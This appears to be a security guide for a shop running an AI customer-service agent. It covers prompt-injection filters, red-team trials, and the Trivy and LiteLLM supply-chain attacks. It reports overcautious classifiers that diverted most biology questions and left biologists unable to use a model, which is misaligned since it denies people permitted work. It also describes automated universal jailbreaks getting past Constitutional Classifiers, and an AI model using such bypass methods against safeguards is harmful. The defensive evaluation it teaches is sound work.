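A supplier's test can hide this problem. In a test set that is half attacks, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. In the company's traffic, where one message in 10,000 is an attack, the wrongful-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the alarms were correct. Buyers should therefore ask for the wrongful-flag rate on ordinary traffic and apply it to their own message volume.

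One way to reduce false alarms is to use a simple filter to pick out suspicious messages and a more accurate one to decide what to do with them. The first filter can be wrong often, because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's classifiers, which works this way. Its first filter is a small program that reads the calculations the protected model is already making, so it adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that reads both the user's request and the model's reply. During a month in shadow mode, the two together flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

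### Computing, delay and wrongful refusals

The Constitutional Classifiers also show how much the running costs of a defence can change in a year. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the first generation cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The successor adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A team that rejected the first version because of its cost would have had good reason to reconsider.

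The evidence of security went out of date faster than the cost figures. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that about 1,700 hours of human attacks on the successor had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across a whole range of forbidden questions. In February, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, presented an automated attack that they believe is the first to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers without human help. By May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that this attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest deployed classifier, depending on the model, and that the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Some earlier jailbreaks had reduced ability much more. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues,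 a jailbroken model's score on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3%.

A test of the classifier alone doesn't cover how its owner can respond to attacks in live use. After its 2025 challenge, Anthropic noted that it could watch real traffic for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and then update the filters. The shop can similarly pass a sender's emails to staff after several flags, although an attacker can keep changing addresses.

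Wrongful refusals can severely affect one group of users even when the average rate is low. Anthropic initially set Claude Fable 5's filters to divert almost all biology questions because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else. Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on how the safeguards disrupted independent tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Professional biologists still couldn't use the model for much of their work, while someone who used it only for programming might never have noticed the filter.

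The delay a defence adds depends on where the check happens. A small filter that reads an email before the agent does may add very little, while a defence that calls another model before each action can add a lot. If the shop's agent normally makes three calls of two seconds each, it finishes in six seconds. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent found 15 times as many calls. With that increase, the shop's agent would take 90 seconds if the calls ran one after another, which is fine for email but too slow for live chat.

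### Is a filter that stops only careless attackers worth having?

Many attackers copy an attack from the internet, send it to thousands of addresses and move on. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some of these people, even though every filter they tested failed against stronger attacks. Whether a filter is worth using depends on how many such attackers there are and how often it inconveniences customers.

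Suppose the shop gets 100 malicious emails a month, 90 of them copied, and each would cost it a $50 refund. A filter that stops 90% of the copied attacks and none of the others saves $4,050 a month. If the shop also gets 20,000 genuine emails a month and the filter wrongly holds back 1% of them, sorting those out at $5 of staff time each costs $1,000. The filter is then worth having if its price is below $3,050 a month. If only ten copied attacks arrive each month, the filter saves just $450 and loses money even if it's free. Cutting wrongful flags to 0.1% would reduce their cost to $100, making the filter worth having at a price below $350 a month.

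The filter prevents less loss if the shop already sends refunds only to the original card. It may also become less useful over time, because careless attackers can copy wording that someone else has found. Ma and colleagues released a library of attacks already tuned to particular models and defences, which helps honest testers but can also be used by careless attackers.

A cheap filter with few false alarms can be worth buying, as long as the shop sets its other limits on the assumption that a determined attacker will get past the filter. An expensive filter, or one that blocks many customers, needs much better evidence that it works.

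### A trial the shop can run

The shop's team can run its own trial on a copy of the agent, with a fake refund system, fake keys and old emails from which it has removed personal details. The team fixes the pass marks before starting, as it did with the removal condition in its decision record. The figures here are examples, and the first two match that condition:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
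| Wrongful actions caused by attacks | No more than half as many as without the filter |
| Genuine emails blocked | Fewer than 1 in 200 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | No more than 2 percentage points below the agent without the filter |
| Delay | Under 5 seconds for 95% of emails |
| Total monthly cost, including staff time | Less than the loss the filter prevents |

The ordinary tasks should come from the shop's own mailbox and include its awkward cases, such as angry customers, forwarded messages, other languages and vague requests. To support the limit of 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, the team needs 600 genuine emails with none wrongly blocked, or about 950 with one wrongly blocked. The team also has to check whether the agent finished each job correctly, because a filter that deletes sentences can let an email through without its order number.

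The team also runs every test with the filter off. This baseline would show whether the model already resists most attacks on its own, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did without DRIFT. It's also worth testing the agent with the refund rule but no filter, since the rule alone may stop most attacks without adding overhead.

Next, someone has to try to beat the filter. The tester should know how the filter works, see whether each attack succeeded, and have a fixed amount of time, perhaps three days. They should start with published attacks, then improve on them, and spend the same effort attacking the agent without the filter. AutoDojo is publicly available and can automate part of this, but Nasr and colleagues' results are a good reason to include a person, who shouldn't work for the filter's supplier. Ma and colleagues point to an image-recognition study that broke 13 defences that had already gone through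 adaptive tests. If the filter runs on the supplier's machines, the shop should get permission before attacking it.

The team should judge success by what happened in the fake refund system. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as graders can be unreliable and that attackers can fool them. The scoring must also be independent of the filter, unlike in Deep and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether the shop's keys leaked, a person should read a sample of the replies that the filter let through.

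The same email can lead an agent to act differently on different days, so the team should run each attack perhaps ten times with the filter and ten times without it, and record how often the attack worked and how many attempts the tester needed before the first success. A filter that the tester first bypassed after 20 minutes and one that took until the third day may end up with the same attack success rate, but the second will put off more attackers.

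If the filter passes, the team has learned that one tester couldn't beat it badly enough in three days to make it fail. That can justify adding the filter to the existing limits. If the tester finds nothing, the team should still not apply the rule of three to the attacks.

A small shop that can't spare someone for three days of adaptive testing can still run the 600 genuine emails, the baseline and a list of published attacks. These would show whether the filter harms ordinary work and whether it stops careless attackers. Without adaptive testing, the shop should assume that a skilled attacker will get past the filter, and set the agent's refund limit on that assumption.

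## When the security tool itself is the way in

Even a filter that passes the shop's trial can give attackers a way in, and security tools make especially good targets. A scanner has to read whatever it checks, so it can often see passwords and keys. Many teams let their tools update automatically to keep up with new threats, so an attacker who controls an update can reach thousands of organisations at once. People also trust security tools, so few would suspect the scanner when a key is stolen.

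In March 2026 the group TeamPCP used Trivy, a free Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws, to steal credentials from build pipelines. The group then used some of those credentials to poison the LiteLLM gateway.

### The attack on Trivy

The break-in began in late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Attackers exploited a wrong setting in the automated jobs that build Trivy on GitHub, where its developers keep the code. They took an access token, which works like a password for software. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later attack to TeamPCP, which used the access Aqua had failed to close.

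Many pipelines run Trivy through a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that a pipeline calls by name and version. The version is usually a tag, a label pointing to one saved state of the code, called a commit. Whoever controls the project can move a tag to a different commit. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the action's 77 tags to commits containing their own code. They did the same to all seven tags of a second action, which installs Trivy, and released a malicious version of Trivy itself.

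A team whose pipeline ran the scan that evening probably wouldn't have noticed anything. The version in its settings hadn't changed, and the attackers had copied the author, date and description of each original commit. The altered script first searched the pipeline's memory and files for passwords, cloud keys and tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled Aqua's. Then it ran the real scan and printed the usual results.

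Aqua's staff identified the attack about three hours later, but according to their list of affected components, the altered action remained a danger until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned customers who had downloaded certain Trivy images between 19 and 23 March, including the one labelled "latest", that attackers might have their credentials.

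Aqua told affected users to replace every secret that the pipeline could reach. For the online shop, that could mean the cloud account's credentials, the database password, the gateway's keys and the token for publishing the shop's code. Removing Trivy would not have helped at that point, because a stolen key works until someone cancels it.

### Two poisoned versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy, and the attackers got the project's token for publishing on PyPI, the main Python package site. They uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in the first version ran when a program loaded the gateway. The second version added a startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing there used LiteLLM.

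A team could receive these versions without choosing LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. The security company GitGuardian counted 1,705 packages that could have installed a malicious version, according to a summary by daily.dev.

A gateway is a rich target because it holds the model suppliers' keys, which a thief can use to run models at the victim's expense or sell to others. The March malware searched settings and files for these keys and for cloud and database passwords. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that malware in an October LiteLLM release also took the suppliers' keys from the gateway's own database.

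The March attack was discovered partly by luck. According to Trend Micro, a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed machines. SOCRadar reports that engineers investigating the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts of how long the poisoned packages were available range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. LiteLLM's own report, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages to stop people from installing them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

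PyPI's figure is more reliable because its staff ran the quarantine and its other numbers are consistent with it. The first user report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, by which time a 40-minute window would have closed. People also downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 downloads a minute, but LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 a minute across all its versions.

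An NHS Digital alert puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the longest duration for the attack, counting until PyPI deleted the files at about 16:00. Teams checking their logs should therefore search the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00, as LiteLLM advised.

PyPI attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a token exposed through Trivy. Dholakia and Jaffer suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's account, and described an upload straight to PyPI that bypassed the project's release process. Both accounts are consistent with an attacker stealing the token from the pipeline and using it elsewhere.

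It is less clear where and when the theft happened. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the token on GitHub's build service and dates the theft to 24 March. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* connects the attack to LiteLLM's pipeline on a different service, CircleCI. Nobody was still distributing a malicious Trivy on 24 March, according to Aqua's and Docker's dates, so the attackers had probably taken the token earlier, unless the pipeline was using a stored copy. On either service, the mistake was to run the scanner where it could read the publishing token.

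The best estimate is that the attack potentially exposed data from about 2,500 organisations. This figure comes from the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, which examined some 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. Hudson Rock traced files to 2,488 organisations, according to GitGuardian (2026), and could not identify the owners of many others. CloudSEK's totals "are not a victim count", as The Hacker News put it, because a captured file doesn't show that anyone used the keys inside. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* misreported the 434,000 files as pipelines, which greatly exaggerates the attack.

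Most of these organisations were exposed through Trivy, not LiteLLM. SOCRadar analysed records for 2,188 of them and found that 2,085 (95%) appeared in the data before 24 March. It rated 56% of the matches as high confidence. The files came from build pipelines, though, so they may not cover laptops and servers where people installed LiteLLM.

At least one exposure led to a serious theft. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy stage to enter a European Commission cloud account. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

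### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated environments and stronger checks. It also added build provenance, a verifiable record of how and where a release was made, so that users could, in its words, "independently verify that a release came from us". On 21 October the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May. Someone at LiteLLM had put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker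 then used the owner's access to take tokens from two engineers.

A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had let any two engineers start and approve a release, to publish fixes more often. The attacker switched off the restrictions on the release repository, pointed it at malicious code, started the release with one token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway.

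PyPI froze the release after about an hour and three-quarters. By then people had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP over its campaign, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

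### What each safeguard would have changed

Pinning Trivy's action to a full commit identifier would have protected most users in March. The identifier is computed from the code and its history, so nobody can change the code and keep the identifier. A pipeline pinned to an older commit would have kept running the old action even after the attackers moved the tags. Aqua calls such pinning the only reliable protection, since GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge even next to poisoned tags.

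PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available. Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because its developers had pinned the software versions inside it. But in October the attacker replaced the image itself, and anyone who downloaded it under the label "latest" got the malware. Users who pinned the image by its fingerprint would have kept the old copy.

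Pinning a package by version number alone is less secure than pinning it by file fingerprint. Until July, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, and a team that had pinned only the version number might have installed it. Willison quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

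Pinning would not have protected a team that chose its new version during the attack, because the team would have pinned the malicious copy. A pinned action can also download other software that isn't pinned. Pinned copies also go out of date. In March LiteLLM suggested version 1.82.6 as a safe one to pin, but it contained the flaw that let outsiders read the gateway's database. A team that pinned it and didn't revisit that choice was open to a different attack a month later.

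Short-lived credentials would have made the stolen publishing token much less useful. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the pipeline gets a new token for each release, and the token soon expires. If the attackers took LiteLLM's token days before using it, an expiring one would have been worthless by then. But malware can use a stolen token immediately, before it expires. LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers by April, and this did not stop the October attacker, who ran the real pipeline and so could publish without stealing a PyPI token. Expiring publishing tokens also don't prevent the misuse of other keys that an organisation forgets to cancel, which attackers used to get into both Aqua and LiteLLM.

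Separating scanning from publishing would have stopped the Trivy compromise from spreading to LiteLLM. A scanner doesn't need to publish anything, so it can run on a separate machine without the publishing token. A hijacked scanner then can't steal the token. This works even if nobody recognises the attack, so it would probably have helped LiteLLM most. It would not have protected secrets the scan needed, such as a password for private container images, or stopped an attacker with the owner's access from removing the separation.

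Limits on outgoing traffic let a pipeline contact only the addresses on a list. The altered Trivy script sent the data it stole to an address that misspelled Aqua's name, which a strict list would have blocked. If that route failed and the script had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the data there. The list would have allowed this for pipelines that get their code from GitHub, because they have to be able to contact it. However, GitHub's default token for pipelines didn't have the necessary permission, so a pipeline without a personal token would have been safe from the second route.

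None of these measures at LiteLLM would certainly have stopped an attacker who controlled its GitHub organisation. Its customers could still protect themselves by using their own pins or by waiting a few days before installing a new release.

### Flaws in other security products

Attackers can exploit a flaw in a security tool without hijacking its updates. For example, picklescan is a widely used scanner that checks AI model files for dangerous commands before they are opened, because models saved in the common "pickle" format can run code when a program opens them. In 2025 the security company JFrog reported that picklescan stopped with an error when an archive contained a wrong checksum, while PyTorch, the software that loads many models, opened the same archive. An attacker could use the wrong checksum to get a malicious model past any pipeline that ignored the error. Picklescan's developer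 has since fixed the flaw.

A guardrail can leak secrets even when it filters correctly. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that some guardrails written by its users had caused its gateway to log access keys in plain text. The guardrails had returned the whole request, including the key, and the gateway logged what they returned. The keys were visible to administrators who could read the spending logs and to anyone with access to the monitoring system.

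Gateways have had more dangerous flaws, though the danger often depends on how a customer has set them up. In 2026 LiteLLM disclosed two ways to get past its login checks. One affected only customers who had switched on an optional login method, and the other required three conditions. A third flaw let an attacker run commands on the server, but only with a valid key. *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026), published by its competitor Tetrate, counted at least six CVE records for the gateway by October, two of them on CISA's list of exploited flaws. In late November LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had finished examining its code and that fixes would follow over the next three to four weeks.

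Products outside AI have this problem too. Google's threat researchers counted 75 flaws that attackers exploited in 2024 before a fix was public, and 20 of them were in security and networking products. These products often sit at the edge of an organisation's network, where anyone on the internet can reach them, and a single flaw can give attackers access to everything behind them.

Such counts can't show whether one product is safer than another. Suppose attackers broke into 20 customers of one gateway and five of another. If the first had 100,000 customers and the second had 1,000, the second would have been 25 times as risky per customer. Suppliers rarely publish reliable figures for how many copies are in use, how many are exposed to outsiders, or how many attacks went unnoticed.

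A high number of reported flaws can also mean that a supplier is working to find them. After March, LiteLLM hired auditors and began paying outsiders who reported serious flaws, and Dholakia and Jaffer published the first results within two weeks. A gateway with no CVE records may be very well made, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it. Buyers will learn more from how a supplier handled its last serious flaw than from the number reported.

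### Vetting a tool and its supplier

The shop can vet a guardrail by asking seven questions about the software and the company behind it. Suppose the guardrail comes in two forms, as a service on the supplier's machines and as a package that the shop can run itself. The answers in this example are invented:

| Check | What to find out | The guardrail for the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
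| Privileges | Which files, keys and tools can it reach, and does it need them all? | It needs only the text of each email, so it gets no gateway key and no access to refunds |
| Data that leaves | What does it send out, who receives it, and how long do they keep it? | The service would receive every customer's email; the package works without an internet connection |
| Update channel | Who can change the code, and can the customer decide when? | The supplier can change the service at any moment; the shop can pin the package |
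| Signed releases | Can the customer verify who built a release, and from what code? | The supplier signs the package and publishes its source code |
| Past flaws and speed of repair | How long did the last serious flaw take to fix, and who heard about it first? | The supplier took nine days and told all its customers together |
| Behaviour on failure | Does it fail open, letting traffic through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it? | It fails open by default; the shop changes this so that unchecked emails go to staff |
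| Exit terms | Can the customer export its settings, have its data deleted and cancel all access? | The supplier deletes the service's data after 30 days; the package leaves nothing with the supplier |

The first answer matters most because it limits what an attacker could gain by hijacking the guardrail. The shop should run the package in its own container, with no keys and no internet connection, and let it return only "pass" or "hold". Some guardrails instead return an edited version of the email, so an attacker who hijacked one could add instructions to the text the agent reads. An attacker who hijacked a pass-or-hold guardrail could let attacks through or delay genuine customers, but the refund cap would still limit the loss.

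Signatures often get more weight than they deserve. A signature can prove that a release came from the supplier's pipeline and has not been changed since, but the October malware in LiteLLM had a valid signature because the attacker controlled the pipeline. Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored signing key, so there is no key for an attacker to steal. An attacker who hijacked the pipeline could still use it to sign malware.

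Comparing the package with the supplier's public source code is a stronger check. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article on the March attack, warns about mismatches between the two. In that attack, the malicious code was in LiteLLM's packages but not in its repository. In October the attacker built the release from a different repository, so a comparison with the official one might have revealed the change. But compiled code is hard to compare this way, and few small teams will check every update.

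The shop should also ask who gets urgent fixes first and whether it would be among them. A public fix can show attackers how a flaw works, and Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents have made this more dangerous because attackers can exploit the flaw before users upgrade. Since November, LiteLLM has therefore distributed fixes for its most severe flaws privately before releasing them to everyone. Attackers went after its database flaw quickly in April, which supports the argument. But users without access to the private fixes stay exposed for longer, and they may be worse off if an attacker obtains one early.

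A supplier's reports after an attack are also evidence. Robert, a blogger who had withheld a recommendation of Trivy until Aqua explained itself, complains that Aqua took 13 days to give useful detail. Jensen and Wang published LiteLLM's October account after two days and openly corrected earlier statements. Prompt and honest reporting helps customers decide which keys to replace, but it doesn't make up for weak security. LiteLLM had also reported promptly in March, before the October attack.

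Given these answers, the shop should choose the package, since it keeps customers' emails in-house and lets the shop decide when to update. But someone at the shop then has to install updates and watch for flaws. If nobody has time, the service may be safer, because the supplier will fix flaws without waiting for the shop. To reduce the risk of exposing customers' details, the shop could remove names, addresses and order numbers from the emails before sending them, and test whether the guardrail still works without them.

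### Should teams stop scanning?

A team that removed scanners from its build pipelines would avoid attacks like the one through Trivy on 19 March, but it would have to find known flaws in its software some other way. Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6, for example, needed to learn in April that it was no longer safe, and a scanner can give that warning automatically. PyPI recommends scanning for this reason, alongside delays on new releases.

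The attack through Trivy depended on a pipeline that fetched the altered code without checking it and then ran it next to valuable credentials. A team can remove both conditions and still scan its code by pinning the scanner to an exact copy and running it on a machine that holds no publishing token or cloud key. It can also let that machine contact only the source of the scanner's flaw data. A hijacked scanner could still hide a flaw from the team or steal the source code, so the files it scans should contain no secrets either.

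Aqua's own commercial product shows that this kind of caution can work. It includes a version of Trivy, but Aqua builds it separately from the public project and reviews new releases before adding them, and the malicious version never got into the product.

A scanner is worth removing if nobody acts on what it finds, because the team takes on the risk of running it without benefiting from its warnings. The team would do better to run one scanner and read its reports than to keep several out of habit.

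## How long to wait before installing new software

The shop has pinned its guardrail to one copy and must now decide when to replace it. A new release may be malicious, and waiting gives other people time to discover and report the problem. But the old version may contain a flaw that attackers already exploit. A team that waited a week before every update would have avoided LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026, but would have been exposed to the flaw in its gateway's database in April.

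### The case for a cooldown

A cooldown makes the waiting automatic. A package manager, the program that downloads and installs other people's code, can ignore any version released less than a set time ago. If that time is seven days and the newest release is two days old, the package manager installs an earlier one.

William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 after examining ten supply-chain attacks. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, reports that in eight of them the attackers had less than a week before someone stopped them. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, quotes Woodruff's view that cooldowns are "empirically effective" and usually free to set up.

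GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a larger review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. A cooldown could have kept out most of the malicious releases that were available for only hours. In September 2025, for example, an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up a password and published altered versions of packages that people download more than two billion times a week. Those versions were available for about two hours. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot, its tool that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that security updates still arrive immediately.

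The attacks of 2026 have been just as short. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) timed five of them, including the October attack on LiteLLM, and the malicious versions lasted between 42 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes. Even that is long enough to do damage. In the attack on axios, a popular JavaScript package, a security company saw the first infection 89 seconds after the malicious version came out.

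All three reviews cover attacks that somebody discovered and reported, so they leave out malicious releases that nobody has noticed. They also mostly cover packages with a great many users. A new AI guardrail might have 200 users, and a week without complaints from them is much weaker evidence that a release is safe than a week without complaints from millions.

Most of the large package managers now offer a cooldown. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, added one in September 2025, and Yarn, Bun and npm followed by February 2026. The main Python installers and Ruby's Bundler also have one. Rust's cooldown was still experimental in August. Nesbitt found that developers of the tools for Go, PHP and Dart were still discussing the idea, and found no discussion for Maven and Gradle, which Java programmers use. The setting has at least fourteen names, so a team that works in several languages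 can easily miss one.

### Who finds the malicious release

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If victims discover the attacks, waiting protects people only because others get hacked first, and it would work less well as more people did it.

The objection is weaker if scanners find the attacks, because a scanner can examine a new package without anyone installing it. The March attack on LiteLLM supports both sides. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that its scanner detected and blocked the malicious versions within seconds. But the public warning came from a user, after the malware had begun to crash machines. Sonatype sells its scanner, and a detection that protects only its customers doesn't shorten the attack for anyone else.

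Other cases are more encouraging. Jurković notes that a security company publicly reported an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, 26 minutes after it began. PyPI's staff and volunteers closed 66% of their malware reports within four hours in 2025 and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. But those times start when somebody makes a report, so they don't include the time it took to notice the malware.

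If everyone waited, scanners would still have those days to check new software, but attacks that only show up when the code runs would go undetected for longer. GitHub's review doesn't separate attacks found by scanning from those found by running the code, so it's hard to know how much protection waiting would still provide.

Paterson proposes instead that the package site hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Debian, a free operating system, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. During the hold, scanners could examine the release, and the site could tell the project's maintainers that it was on its way. This would protect people who never set up a cooldown, as well as developers who set one up for one project but install a package outside it. But the site would need staff to let urgent fixes through, and PyPI has one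 full-time safety employee. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the npm site has taken a smaller step and now scans packages when they are published.

A central queue looks like the better system, but not having one is a poor reason for the shop to install everything on the first day. Nobody at the shop looks for malware, so if it were infected, other users would probably get no warning.

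The blogger insanitybit points out that Woodruff's figures come from a world in which most targets update quickly. If most of them waited a week, attackers could write malware that stayed dormant for two. A cooldown would still give scanners time to read the dormant code, and a project's real maintainers time to notice a release they hadn't made. It would do little against an attacker who is the maintainer. The back door that the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, hid in it took five weeks to discover. Teams can combine a cooldown with the defence insanitybit prefers, which is to stop packages from reading files and using the network while they install. This would help however long the attacker waited.

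### The Nx case

In May 2026 a developer installed a malicious package even though the project had a seven-day cooldown. Hsu (2026) describes the incident in *Postmortem*, written for Nx, which makes tools for software developers.

On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages. That evening, an Nx contributor working on a project outside the company ran a routine installation with pnpm. The project's settings required every package to be at least seven days old, but the project had pinned pnpm to version 10.14, and pnpm did not support that setting until version 10.16. Version 10.14 ignored the setting without warning and installed a package that attackers had published 77 minutes earlier.

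The malware took the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. A week later, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, in the contributor's name. It was available for less than 40 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations, a gap that Nx had not yet explained. GitHub's security chief named the extension as the source of a break-in that took about 3,800 of the company's internal code repositories, according to Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*.

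A working cooldown of even one day would have prevented the first theft, because npm had removed all the malicious TanStack versions within five hours. Checking signatures would not have helped, because the packages came from TanStack's own release process. The malware started from a script that ran during installation, so blocking such scripts, as npm 12 now does by default, might also have stopped it.

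An Nx maintainer learned of the malicious extension from an automatic email that VS Code's marketplace sends after every upload. The maintainer wasn't expecting a release and withdrew the extension 11 minutes after the email arrived. A second marketplace sent no email, and the extension stayed there for another 22 minutes. This supports Paterson's proposal, because if the marketplaces had held the release for a day, the same email would have reached the maintainer before anyone could install the extension.

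npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error on any setting they don't recognise. A team with older tools can check its cooldown by trying to install something released that day. If the installation succeeds, the cooldown isn't working.

It also helps to enforce the rule in one place. Jurković put a proxy, a server that relays downloads, between a company's machines and the public package sites. A setting in one project protects only that project, while the proxy also covers laptops and forgotten build files. It blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases. The company saw little benefit, as is usual with a precaution against rare events.

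### When an old release changes

Cooldowns rely on a release staying the same after it comes out. But attackers moved Trivy's old tags to malicious code and kept the original dates. Nesbitt notes that Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub Action by the date of the commit behind its tag. The malicious code would therefore have looked old enough to install.

Python packages had a similar weakness until July 2026, when PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. A release can contain several files for different Python versions and kinds of computer, and the installer picks the one that fits, even if somebody added it years after the others.

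PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that developers had discussed a time limit since January 2024 but delayed it because some projects relied on adding files later to support new versions of Python. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI's staff found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, the developers' discussion of the change, counts 1,295 projects that had added any file that late in about a year. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead.

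The rule leaves a gap for teams with a seven-day cooldown, because a ten-day-old release has passed their wait but still accepts new files. A tool would hold back a late addition if it checked the upload time PyPI records for each file, rather than only the release date. PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, since they cannot confirm that a release is closed. Pinning each file by its fingerprint avoids the problem.

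### How fast attackers use a published flaw

Waiting is riskier if attackers exploit flaws soon after disclosure. Several organisations measure how quickly this happens, but they use different start and end points. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, while Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) uses CISA's. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's security company, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for earlier years. Resilient Cyber describes the data behind Zero Day Clock.

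| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Median time from a CVE record's publication to its place on VulnCheck's list | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list, for flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10 | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Kutscher | Mean time from the release of a fix to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
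| Resilient Cyber | Median time from disclosure to the first observed exploit | 771 days (2018) | 4 hours (2024) |

All four figures have fallen, but they can't be averaged or compared. Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers often started before a fix existed, when installing fixes faster wouldn't have helped. A few flaws that attackers had used for months could lower the mean a lot. Zero Day Clock's figures may exaggerate the trend, because recently disclosed flaws haven't been public long enough to be exploited years after disclosure.

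These figures also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that timing varied widely even among the 495 exploited flaws added to its list in the first half of 2026. Attackers were already using 23% of them by the day the CVE record came out, and began using another 15% within a month. The remaining 61% took longer, often more than a year. A week's delay therefore matters a great deal for a few flaws, though it makes no difference for most. Security products need particular attention because Garrity found that attackers seemed to exploit them faster than most other kinds of software.

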